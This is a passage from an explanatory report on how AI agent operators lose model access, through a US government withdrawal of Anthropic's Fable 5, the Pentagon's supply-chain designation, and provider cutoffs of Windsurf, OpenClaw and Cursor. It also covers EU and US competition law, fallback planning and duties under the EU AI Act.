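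Commerce could reply that people can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The essay responds that the rules on foreigners inside the country exclude compiled software, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original program from it. The possibility of copying therefore doesn't seem to be enough for those rules to apply. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

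The export order affected other providers too. An executive order from early June had set up a voluntary scheme that let developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the scheme. It is hardly voluntary if a company that declines might lose its product overnight. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request.

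### The Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label

The government's June order to Anthropic also affected the customers who used its models, a few months after the government had put pressure on the company through its customers.

Anthropic's terms banned the Defense Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted permission for every lawful use, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to end all business with the company. That label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage national security systems. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

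The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how quickly this spread. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade groups reported that contractors had to rebuild products that used Claude. These operators had much the same work to do as Fable 5's customers in June, even though Claude was still running.

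The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't. The national security version runs on systems where Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon's concern applies much more to an ordinary commercial API, where the provider can do all three.

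Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled in August that most of them were unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

Anthropic lost a second case, over a parallel designation under a different law, on 25 September. A federal appeals court in Washington held by two votes to one that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. This argument is stronger than the one about a remote switch, since a provider does decide how it trains the next version. The dissenting judge replied that the law wasn't aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront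 enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the August ruling against the wider measures remained in effect after the appeal decision. Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

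### A quick way to recall a dangerous model

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide within hours of receiving one letter. If the model had been helping people make a biological weapon, that speed could have saved many lives. No government could get downloaded copies of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 withdrawn in this way. This is a serious argument for keeping the most capable models with a few providers that a government can reach.

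A letter like this takes effect just as fast when the evidence behind it is poor. Lutnick didn't have to publish any reasons or persuade another department. Users abroad had the least protection, since the order treated them as the danger and they can't vote out the government that issued it. A hospital in Lyon could lose an agent it relies on without French officials having any say.

Careless use also weakens this power, because every abrupt order gives operators another reason to keep a model that no government can switch off. Gloster warned that blunt restrictions could "push workarounds into less transparent channels", where neither a provider nor a government would notice misuse.

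Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Such a law could let officials suspend a model immediately, but make the order expire after perhaps ten days unless they publish their evidence and an independent body agrees. Some evidence would have to stay secret, but the independent body could still read it.

Reviewers would also need a way to judge how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's evidence is right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure, and an order based on it would probably have expired.

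### Planning for the next outage

Operators can't prevent such orders, but they can arrange a backup provider. Suppose an agent can use two providers, each available 99.5 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025 percent of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. If something they share also takes both down 0.1 percent of the time, the total rises to about 9 hours a year.

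| Arrangement (hypothetical figures) | Time without a working model per year |
|---|---|
| One provider | 44 hours |
| Two providers with independent failures | 13 minutes |
| Two providers with a shared cause of failure | About 9 hours |
| Two independent providers, but the switch fails one time in five | About 9 hours |

Operators can easily overlook causes that would make two providers unavailable at once. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for much of the web, cut many users off from both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Two providers may also depend on the same cloud region, or the operator may reach both through one gateway.

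Availability figures like these wouldn't have prepared anyone for June. Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days, which is roughly ten years' worth of downtime for a service that is available 99.5 percent of the time. The best backup depends on what fails:

| Backup for Fable 5 | If the government withdraws Fable 5 | If Anthropic's service fails | If an order covers all US providers |
|---|---|---|---|
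| An older Claude model | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Another US company's model | Works | Works, unless they share a cause | Fails |
| An open-weight model on the operator's own machines | Works | Works | Works |

The open-weight model covers the most cases, but the operator has to run it and supply its safeguards. For most companies, a second provider is enough. It also helps if the first provider cuts them off for commercial reasons. A fallback plan should cover at least the following:

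- **Where the agent calls a model.** Greenberg Traurig advises checking model names, aliases, routing rules and products from other suppliers.
- **An account that is ready to use.** The second provider needs working keys and rate limits high enough for the agent's full traffic.
- **Permission to switch.** Customer contracts and data rules must allow the second provider to receive the data.
- **Test results for the whole agent.** The backup model needs its own tests, and fewer permissions if it is easier to manipulate.
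- **A safe way to stop.** The framework should save each task's state and record which actions it has completed.
- **A person in charge.** Someone has to decide when to switch, tell customers, and decide when to switch back.

In the last row of the first table, a backup that fails to start in one outage out of five adds as much downtime as the shared cause does, so the operator has to test the switch to the backup. It can find such faults by blocking its main provider on a quiet day and letting the agent run on the backup for a few hours.

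The test should interrupt the agent mid-task to confirm that the backup model doesn't repeat a payment the agent has already made.

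## Windsurf, OpenClaw and Cursor: model providers that compete with their customers

An operator can also lose its model because the provider no longer wants it as a customer. Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, so both companies compete with many of the coding tools that buy their models. Between June 2025 and August 2026, they restricted access for two well-known tools and announced they would end access for a third.

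### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf, formerly called Codeium, makes a code editor with a built-in agent. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy the company for about $3 billion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Anthropic then withdrew almost all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf could still buy some capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, but not enough for all its users.

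Windsurf removed those models from free accounts and trials, except for users who connected their own Anthropic API keys. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 was available only to users with their own keys. Windsurf also temporarily cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to give users an alternative.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and that Anthropic was short of computing power, which it wanted to use for lasting partnerships. Windsurf replied in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and warned that Anthropic's conduct would harm others in the industry. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) pointed out that nobody had confirmed the sale, so Anthropic had cut off a company that was still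 independent as far as the public knew.

The shortage of computing power can explain only part of this. A request sent with a user's own key needs as much computing power as one that Windsurf pays for, although the change may have eased the shortage because people who pay for each request themselves probably send fewer. But the shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic chose Windsurf.

OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired some of Windsurf's staff, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the company in July. TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) reported that Anthropic then restored direct access, weeks after withdrawing it. In a note to staff about the purchase, Cognition described Windsurf's editor as "now with full access to the latest Claude models". Devin competes with Claude Code, so Anthropic was evidently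 willing to supply a rival framework but objected to supplying one that a rival model provider was about to own.

### OpenClaw, April 2026

People who ran OpenClaw on Claude could pay per token through the API or connect a Claude subscription, which has a flat monthly fee and usage limits. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover outside frameworks such as OpenClaw. Users could still pay per token, but heavy users faced a much larger bill.

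Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said the company hadn't designed its subscriptions for the way these tools use the model and had to manage its capacity. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's founder, complained that Anthropic had copied popular features into its own closed framework and then locked out open source. Steinberger had recently joined OpenAI, which gave him a commercial interest in the dispute as well as a personal one.

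OpenAI made the opposite choice. In August, software developer Reece (2026) wrote in *More on Cursor* that a $20 OpenAI subscription worked in OpenClaw and in Apple's programming tool Xcode, but not in Cursor. Reece proposed a portable subscription that any editor could accept without first negotiating with the model provider. That would help small frameworks most, since they have little to offer a provider in return.

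### Cursor, August to December 2026

SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, agreed in June to buy the company behind Cursor. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that SpaceX paid $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August. Cursor's editor offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as Cursor's own, and its new owner develops the competing Grok models.

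On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor. A change-of-control clause gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, 76 days after the notice, and described this as the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor would keep the existing models until then but receive no new ones, including Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released.

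OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, citing the conduct of two other Musk companies. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk acquired Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026), that admission concerned distillation. OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor of anything and praised its team.

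OpenAI also made a safety argument in the notice, writing that more capable models gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used them. Earlier in August it had said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. That is a good reason to be careful about who gets Astra, but a weaker one for withdrawing older models that OpenAI kept selling to almost anyone with an API account.

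Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, replied that OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were still talking. He added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be neutral infrastructure. The 5 percent figure was meant to reassure customers, and Truell had reason to choose a measure that made the loss look small. A developer who uses an OpenAI model only for the hardest bugs generates little traffic but might still miss the model badly.

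By contrast, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said within hours that the company would add computing power for Claude in Cursor, although SpaceX was as much a rival to Anthropic as OpenAI would have been as Windsurf's owner. In January, Anthropic had cut off xAI engineers who were using Claude through Cursor. Anthropic didn't explain why it treated Cursor differently from Windsurf. State of AI suggests that Cursor brings in too much revenue for Anthropic to give up, and that Anthropic depends on computing power it has rented from SpaceX since May. Both explanations are guesses, but they fit the facts better than any general principle about supplying competitors.

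OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived in November, and Cursor never lost access. On 2 December the two sides announced a new agreement, days after SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) reported that the deal covers the GPT-6 family and expands access to the Astra models. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by both companies. The agreement also adds stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, which suggests that distillation was a real concern and not only an excuse. The announcement describes those protections only in general terms, so other operators can't copy them.

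### What a personal API key would have restored

OpenAI planned to end its contract with Cursor but would still have sold API access to individual developers. They could have connected their own keys to Cursor, but this would have restored only part of the product. The table combines Cursor's *Bring your own API key* with a list of exclusions from *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026).

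| Part of Cursor | With a personal OpenAI key |
|---|---|
| Chat with an OpenAI model the developer picks | Works, and OpenAI bills the developer for each token |
| Tab, which completes code as the developer types | Runs on Cursor's own models, whatever key the developer has |
| Auto, which picks a model for each request | The key doesn't apply |
| Cloud and background agents, and scheduled automations | The key doesn't apply |
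| Cursor's command-line tool, API and software library | The key doesn't apply |
| Cursor's zero data retention policy | Doesn't cover requests made with the key |

The missing parts matter most to people who use Cursor as an agent rather than just as an editor. A developer could still have asked an OpenAI model a question in the chat window, but a team that used a background agent to fix bugs overnight would have had to switch it to another company's model.

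The choice of models may have been limited even in chat. Cursor lists only "standard, non-reasoning chat models" for OpenAI keys, but Reece wrote that GPT-5.6 would still work with a key. According to a Cursor forum thread, *Please describe how OpenAI keys is working*, some of the agent's work runs on Cursor's custom models and is billed through Cursor even when the developer has connected a key. Developers could also have installed OpenAI's Codex extension in the editor. That would have restored an OpenAI agent, but with OpenAI's framework, permissions and approval steps instead of Cursor's.

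Using its own key also changes what a business pays. Cursor charges businesses on its team plans $0.25 per million tokens on most outside models, even when they use their own key. For ten developers who each use 500 million tokens a month, the monthly fee would be $1,250, on top of OpenAI's charges. The business would also lose any discount Cursor had negotiated.

Personal keys wouldn't have kept OpenAI's outputs away from SpaceX. Cursor builds the final prompt on its own servers, so it receives every request together with the developer's key, and the replies presumably come back the same way. If OpenAI worried that SpaceX would collect those replies to train Grok, ending the contract would have reduced the collection but not prevented it. But with personal keys, OpenAI would have gained a direct contract with each developer and a separate account to monitor, so it could have blocked one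 abusive developer without cutting off the rest, as with safety identifiers.

### Refusal to supply

Companies are normally free to choose their customers. Competition law makes an exception when a very powerful company refuses to sell something its rivals need. Lawyers call this "refusal to supply", and the European and American tests for it differ.

#### The European test

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans the abuse of a dominant position. A company is dominant if it can act largely without regard to its competitors and customers. EU courts presume dominance above a market share of about 50 percent, though a company with a smaller share can also be dominant.

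The main precedent on refusal is *Bronner*, a 1998 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home delivery network. The court held that a refusal is abusive only if it would probably eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, has no objective justification, and concerns an indispensable service. A service isn't indispensable if that company has an alternative, even a less convenient one. The publisher lost because it could distribute its newspaper by post or through shops.

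Cursor would fail this test by a wide margin. It would have to show that OpenAI is dominant, which is hard when Anthropic and Google sell models of similar quality and many large companies buy from more than one of the three. OpenAI's models were also plainly not indispensable to Cursor, since about 95 percent of its traffic already went to other models.

Customers have a better argument under a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice. Google had refused to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The Court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing access can be abusive even if the platform isn't indispensable. It can be enough that access would make the app more attractive to consumers and the refusal could harm competition. A public API is arguably that kind of platform, since providers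 build it for outside developers.

But the judgment helps only against a dominant company. OpenAI would probably still win, but Anthropic would face more legal risk if it cut Cursor off. State of AI describes Claude as the most heavily used model family in Cursor. If a regulator defined the market narrowly, as the best models for coding agents, Anthropic's share might be large enough for the regulator to consider whether it is dominant. A popular new model from a competitor could lower that share within months.

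#### The American test

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids companies from acquiring or keeping a monopoly by improper means. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist may generally refuse to help its rivals.

The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen and had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and wouldn't sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. The court concluded that the company had given up profitable sales to weaken a competitor. The court said in *Trinko* that this case was at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability.

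OpenAI's notice resembles *Aspen Skiing* in that it would have ended nearly four years of voluntary and presumably profitable business, but the differences are bigger. OpenAI has no obvious monopoly, and it would have kept selling to Cursor's users at its standard prices, which the ski company refused to do. OpenAI's explanation also makes business sense without any plan to exclude a rival, since a company may reasonably want to stop dealing with a customer if it believes the customer's new owner has broken earlier contracts.

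#### When the reason is safety

Both systems let a company defend a refusal with a legitimate reason, which can include security. In the Android Auto case, the court accepted that a company may refuse access that would endanger the platform's security. AI providers need this defense because a law that made them supply everyone would weaken their ability to cut off people who use agents for hacking or fraud.

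The defence is also easy to abuse. Outsiders can't examine the traffic that led a provider to distrust a customer, and the provider may earn more from its own agent once the customer is gone. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal strengthened Codex and turned access to models into a competitive weapon. A court could test the safety reason by asking whether a milder measure would have worked. In Cursor's case, the December agreement suggests that technical limits on the use of outputs were a workable alternative. OpenAI could answer that those limits didn't exist in August and that SpaceX accepted them only because it was about to lose access.

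A court would also count the timing against a provider. A reason in the contract that the provider has already applied to other customers is much more convincing than one it first raises in the week a competitor buys the customer. OpenAI at least named its concerns publicly and gave as much notice as it could. Anthropic gave Windsurf a few days and said openly that the prospective owner was the main problem.

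### Margin squeeze

A provider can also harm a rival without refusing to supply it. One way is a margin squeeze, in which a company sells an ingredient to rivals and also sells a finished product made from it. The company charges so much for the ingredient and so little for the product that even an efficient rival can't make a profit.

The usual test asks whether the company's own product would make money if it had to buy the ingredient at the price it charges rivals:

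*margin* = *retail price* − *price of the ingredient* − *other costs of the product*

If the margin is negative, the company may be squeezing its rivals. Here the finished product is a coding agent such as Claude Code, the retail price is the subscription price, and the ingredient is API access to the model.

#### The OpenClaw figures

Anthropic's most expensive individual plan cost $200 a month at the time. One OpenClaw user reported that the same kind of work cost $25 to $50 a day at metered prices, or $750 to $1,500 over 30 days. A rival that paid Anthropic those metered prices and charged $200 a month for its own agent would lose $550 to $1,300 a month on that user, even with no other costs. To break even, it would have to charge about four to seven and a half times Anthropic's price.

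That looks like a severe squeeze, but it is one person's bill. A flat-rate plan works like a gym membership, in which people who rarely come help pay for those who come every day. The margin therefore depends on the average subscriber. Suppose light users need $50 worth of metered access a month, and heavy users need either of the two amounts above:

| Share of heavy users | Average if a heavy user costs $750 | Average if a heavy user costs $1,500 |
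|---|---|---|
| 5% | $85 | $122.50 |
| 10% | $120 | $195 |
| 20% | $190 | $340 |
| 30% | $260 | $485 |

A rival with the same mix of customers could match the $200 price in the first two rows if its other costs were low, but it would lose money in the last row. Only Anthropic knows the real mix, so outsiders can't tell from the reported bill whether there was a squeeze.

The average also has a weakness. People who install an agent to work around the clock are likely to be heavy users, so OpenClaw probably attracts few light users to balance them. A framework could therefore be unable to match Anthropic's price even if the plan passed the test. Anthropic would benefit from the usual European approach, in which authorities use the dominant company's own customers and costs to ask whether an equally efficient rival could survive.

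Margin squeeze also fits OpenClaw awkwardly, because OpenClaw is free software and doesn't buy or resell access to Claude. Its users pay Anthropic directly. The complaint is that Anthropic gives a large discount to people who use its own framework, which a European lawyer might call tying or discrimination instead. Margin squeeze fits Cursor better, since Cursor buys models over the API and sells subscriptions that compete with Claude Code.

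#### Capacity as a defence

Anthropic's best defence is that agents can use far more computing power than its plans were priced for. Suppose an ordinary subscriber uses the model for two hours a day and an agent uses it for 24. If 5 percent of subscribers ran such an agent, average use would rise from 2 hours to 3.1, and Anthropic would need 55 percent more capacity for the same revenue. It might have to slow the service for everyone or raise the price.

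Outside frameworks may also use that capacity less efficiently. A framework that arranges its prompts well can read most of its text from the prompt cache, which in June cost a tenth of the normal input price. If a day's input would cost $50 without caching, reading 90 percent of it from the cache and writing the rest to the cache at 1.25 times the normal price would cut the bill to $10.75. Anthropic can make Claude Code reuse text this way, but it has little control over how other frameworks build their prompts.

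This defence supports a limit on heavy use better than a rule about frameworks. Someone who runs Claude Code all day may take up as much capacity as someone who runs OpenClaw, and Anthropic could cap both by how much computing they use. If it restricts only the outside framework, it has to show that the difference between the two is large and that a common cap wouldn't solve the problem. Anthropic could answer that its plans already had caps, which it set on the assumption that most people wouldn't reach them.

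#### How the law treats it

In Europe, a margin squeeze can be an abuse in its own right. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), a Swedish broadband case, the Court of Justice held that a squeeze can be abusive even if the input the company sells to its rivals isn't indispensable. An authority still has to prove that the company is dominant and that the squeeze is likely to harm competition. The company can defend itself by showing that the benefit to consumers outweighs the harm.

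The US Supreme Court left little room for the theory in *linkLine* (2009), a case about internet providers that rented telephone lines from a rival. If a company has no duty to sell the ingredient and its retail price isn't unlawfully low, its wholesale and retail prices together don't break the law. A price is unlawfully low only if it is below the company's own costs and the company has a realistic prospect of recovering its losses later by charging more.

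American plaintiffs would therefore need to know Anthropic's costs, which can't be worked out from the metered price. If serving a heavy user cost Anthropic a tenth of the metered price, $1,500 of use would cost it $150, and it would make a profit on the $200 plan. If it cost half, Anthropic would lose $550 on that user, though perhaps not on its subscribers as a whole. The plaintiffs would also have to show that Anthropic could later raise its prices without losing its customers to Google or OpenAI.

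### What competition authorities have done

As of early December 2026, no publicly known competition case in the EU, the UK or the US concerned Windsurf, OpenClaw or Cursor. There may have been complaints, since authorities don't announce every one. But authorities have studied the market for AI models, and their concerns apply to these disputes.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went furthest on access to the models themselves. In its first review, in September 2023, it proposed non-binding principles that included the freedom to switch between models or use several at once, and fair dealing by companies that sell both models and products based on them. In an April 2024 update, it warned that companies controlling important inputs might restrict access to them to protect themselves from competition. Since January 2025 the CMA has also been able to set conduct rules for companies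 it designates as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity. Its first designations, in October 2025, covered Google's search engine and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google, but not access to AI models.

The European Commission published a policy brief on competition in generative AI in September 2024. Its closest known case to Cursor's is an investigation into Meta, opened in December 2025. Meta had barred providers of general-purpose AI assistants from using WhatsApp's business tools to reach people. Those AI companies wanted access to another company's platform, whereas Cursor needs access to AI companies' models. Both situations raise much the same question of whether the owner of a widely used service may shut out companies that compete with its own AI.

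The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on the largest platforms without requiring proof of abuse in each case. It covers listed kinds of service, such as search engines, app stores and cloud computing, but has no separate category for AI models. The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers the right to switch providers with at most two months' notice. That may help an operator leave a provider, but it doesn't require the provider to keep an operator.

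In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Its staff report of January 2025 warned that they could make it harder for the developers to switch providers and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. The staff did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law. Operators have the same worries about their model providers.

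In July 2024 the EU, UK and US authorities also issued a joint statement on competition in AI, which set out the principles of fair dealing, interoperability and choice. The statement gives operators no right they could use against a provider.

Ordinary cases would also be too slow to help. Windsurf regained its access within weeks, and OpenAI dropped its plan for Cursor after about three months, while a full investigation often takes years. Authorities can order a company to keep supplying a customer during an investigation, but only after showing that the case is urgent and probably well founded. A small operator that lost its model on five days' notice might go out of business before a regulator had defined the relevant market.

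### How easily an operator can switch

Both legal theories depend on whether customers can switch to another provider. If an operator can change models in an afternoon, no provider has much power over it. The disputes contain evidence both for and against switching being that easy.

Cursor is the best example of an operator that could switch models. Its users could already choose between several companies' models. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) argued that OpenAI's leverage was weaker than it looked, because Cursor and SpaceX had released Grok 4.5 together in July. Cursor had also used open-weight models to reduce its dependence. Amplifying, which tracks software companies, reports that Cursor built its Composer models on open models from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that Cursor describes Composer 2.5 as more than 85 percent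 its own work.

Cursor made that investment because it had depended heavily on Anthropic. Anthropic also depended on Cursor, whose business at one point reportedly brought in 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue. A customer of that size can negotiate, and Anthropic would have hurt itself by cutting Cursor off. Few operators have that protection or the money to train their own model.

Some parts of an agent are easy to move to another model provider. According to Popular AI, developers can keep their source code, tests, prompts and written project instructions. Many frameworks also support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to an agent, although the setup differs between frameworks. OpenClaw's list of fallback models also makes switching easier.

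Other parts are tied to one supplier. An account's stored memory and automations that run on the supplier's servers may not transfer. Cursor's personal-key option is a small example, because it lacks some functions, and a team using it could keep the model but lose the background agent it relied on. IDC expects models and frameworks to become more tightly integrated, which would tie more of an agent's functions to one supplier.

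Prompts fall in between. An operator can copy the text to another model in seconds, but it may not work as well there. Suppose the accounting software company has spent months refining its instructions so that one model asks before it pays a new account. Given the same instructions, another model might ask about every payment, or about none. To find out, the company has to repeat its tests, including those for prompt injection, and then adjust the instructions to fix any failures. The ledger lookup in the payment tool wouldn't need to change.

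The cost of retesting and adjusting an agent for a new model depends more on the agent than on how many people use it, which puts small operators at a disadvantage. Suppose the work takes an engineer three weeks, at $3,000 a week, and the new model is 25 percent cheaper. A company that spends $4,000 a month on its model would save $1,000 a month and need nine months to recover the $9,000. A company that spends $400,000 a month would recover it in less than three days. The small company may stay with a provider that treats it badly, even though it is technically able to leave.

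Windsurf's case shows that an alternative model has to be good enough as well as available. Windsurf already offered Gemini, but it discounted Gemini to get people to use it and kept looking for more Claude capacity. The xAI engineers who lost Claude in January had their company's own model, but their co-founder still told them to expect lower productivity. Both examples come from a time when Anthropic had a reputation as the leader in coding. The Decoder had already noted in June 2025 that the best models were close in quality, so the preference for Claude may have been partly habit. Since then, competing models have improved and open-weight models have become much more widely used, which should make switching easier than it was for Windsurf.

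The length of notice can matter as much as the technology. Cursor had 76 days to prepare, and Windsurf had less than a week. If testing a new model takes three weeks, an operator in Windsurf's position would have to put a poorly tested model in charge of its customers' files or turn the agent off, while one in Cursor's position would have time to finish testing. Cursor's customers had never seen the clause that nearly removed OpenAI's models from their editor. State of AI advises businesses to ask the makers of their tools whether a model provider can cancel after a change of ownership, how much notice it must give, and which models the contract guarantees.

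## Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

Contracts settle what a model provider owes an operator, but not who is responsible to the people an agent affects. In the European Union, the AI Act partly settles this by giving different duties to three parties. The model provider supplies a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude. The builder uses that model to make an AI system and sells it under its own name. The Act calls the builder a "provider" too. The deployer uses the system in its work. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, confirms that the Act covers companies that sell AI in the EU, including those based elsewhere.

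Suppose a 12-person company in Ghent builds a recruitment agent on an American provider's hosted model. The agent reads applications, scores them and sends the employer a ranked list. A private medical laboratory uses it to hire technicians and receives 2,000 applications. The Ghent company, which holds the account with the model provider, is the builder, and the laboratory is the deployer.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

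Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and recruitment is listed as a high-risk use. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
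| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* stresses that the duties on general-purpose models were not postponed. The amendment had already postponed the high-risk duties, which Chaturvedi and colleagues describe as having applied since August 2026. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give the EU more time.

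For some builders, the delay could last much longer than 16 months. A system on the market before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, and one lawful sale before that date also covers later copies of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. If the Ghent company sells its agent to a single customer in November 2027, it could keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk duties.

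A candidate whom the agent wrongly rejects today therefore has to rely on other laws, mainly against the laboratory. EU equality law forbids hiring practices that put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, even unintentionally. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists seven EU laws, including the GDPR, that can apply to an agent's builder alongside the AI Act.

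### What the model provider owes the builder

Article 53 requires model providers to give builders enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. An annex sets the minimum, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, how it works with outside software, the largest input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. Model providers can still protect their trade secrets.

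The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which model providers can follow to show that they comply, adds a deadline. Signatories promise to answer a builder's request for further necessary information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

This is useful but general. The Ghent company would want to know whether the model scores people with foreign names lower, and the annex doesn't require anyone to test for that. It also doesn't mention safety classifiers or require notice when they change.

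Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must test the model against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the model from theft.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains how the Code of Practice applies these duties. Model providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also test how a model behaves with the tools and surrounding software that agents use. This partly answers the objection that most published tests cover only the model.

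The Code also requires model providers to decide who within their own company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. All four are roles within the model provider, so they don't determine how responsibility is divided between the provider and the Ghent company.

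### What the builder and the employer must do

From December 2027, the Ghent company will carry most of the duties for a new recruitment agent.

| Duty | Model provider | Ghent company | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Documents the model for builders | Writes instructions for the laboratory | Follows the instructions |
| Risk | Reduces systemic risks | Manages the agent's risks for as long as it is in use | Monitors the agent and suspends it if it poses a risk |
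| Accuracy | No duty specific to hiring | Tests the agent and states how accurate it is | Checks that the data it supplies is relevant |
| Human oversight | None for the agent | Lets people override and stop the agent | Assigns trained people with authority to do so |
| Logs | None for the agent | Builds in automatic logs and keeps those it holds for at least six months | Keeps the logs it holds for at least six months |
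| Approval | None for the agent | Assesses the agent itself, declares that it complies and registers it | None |
| Candidates | None | None directly | Tells them about the agent and explains its role in a decision if they ask |
| Serious incidents | Reports those linked to systemic risk | Reports to the national authority | Tells the Ghent company immediately |

An agent that only converts CVs to a common format might not fall under the high-risk rules, since the Act exempts some narrow tasks. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and scoring candidates is a form of profiling.

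The Ghent company will find it hard to state how accurate its agent is. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act's accuracy rule suits tasks with a known right answer, such as recognising an image, but many agent tasks have none. Two experienced recruiters, for example, may disagree about the best technician. The company can still measure whether the agent gives the same application the same score twice, and whether changing only the applicant's name changes the score.

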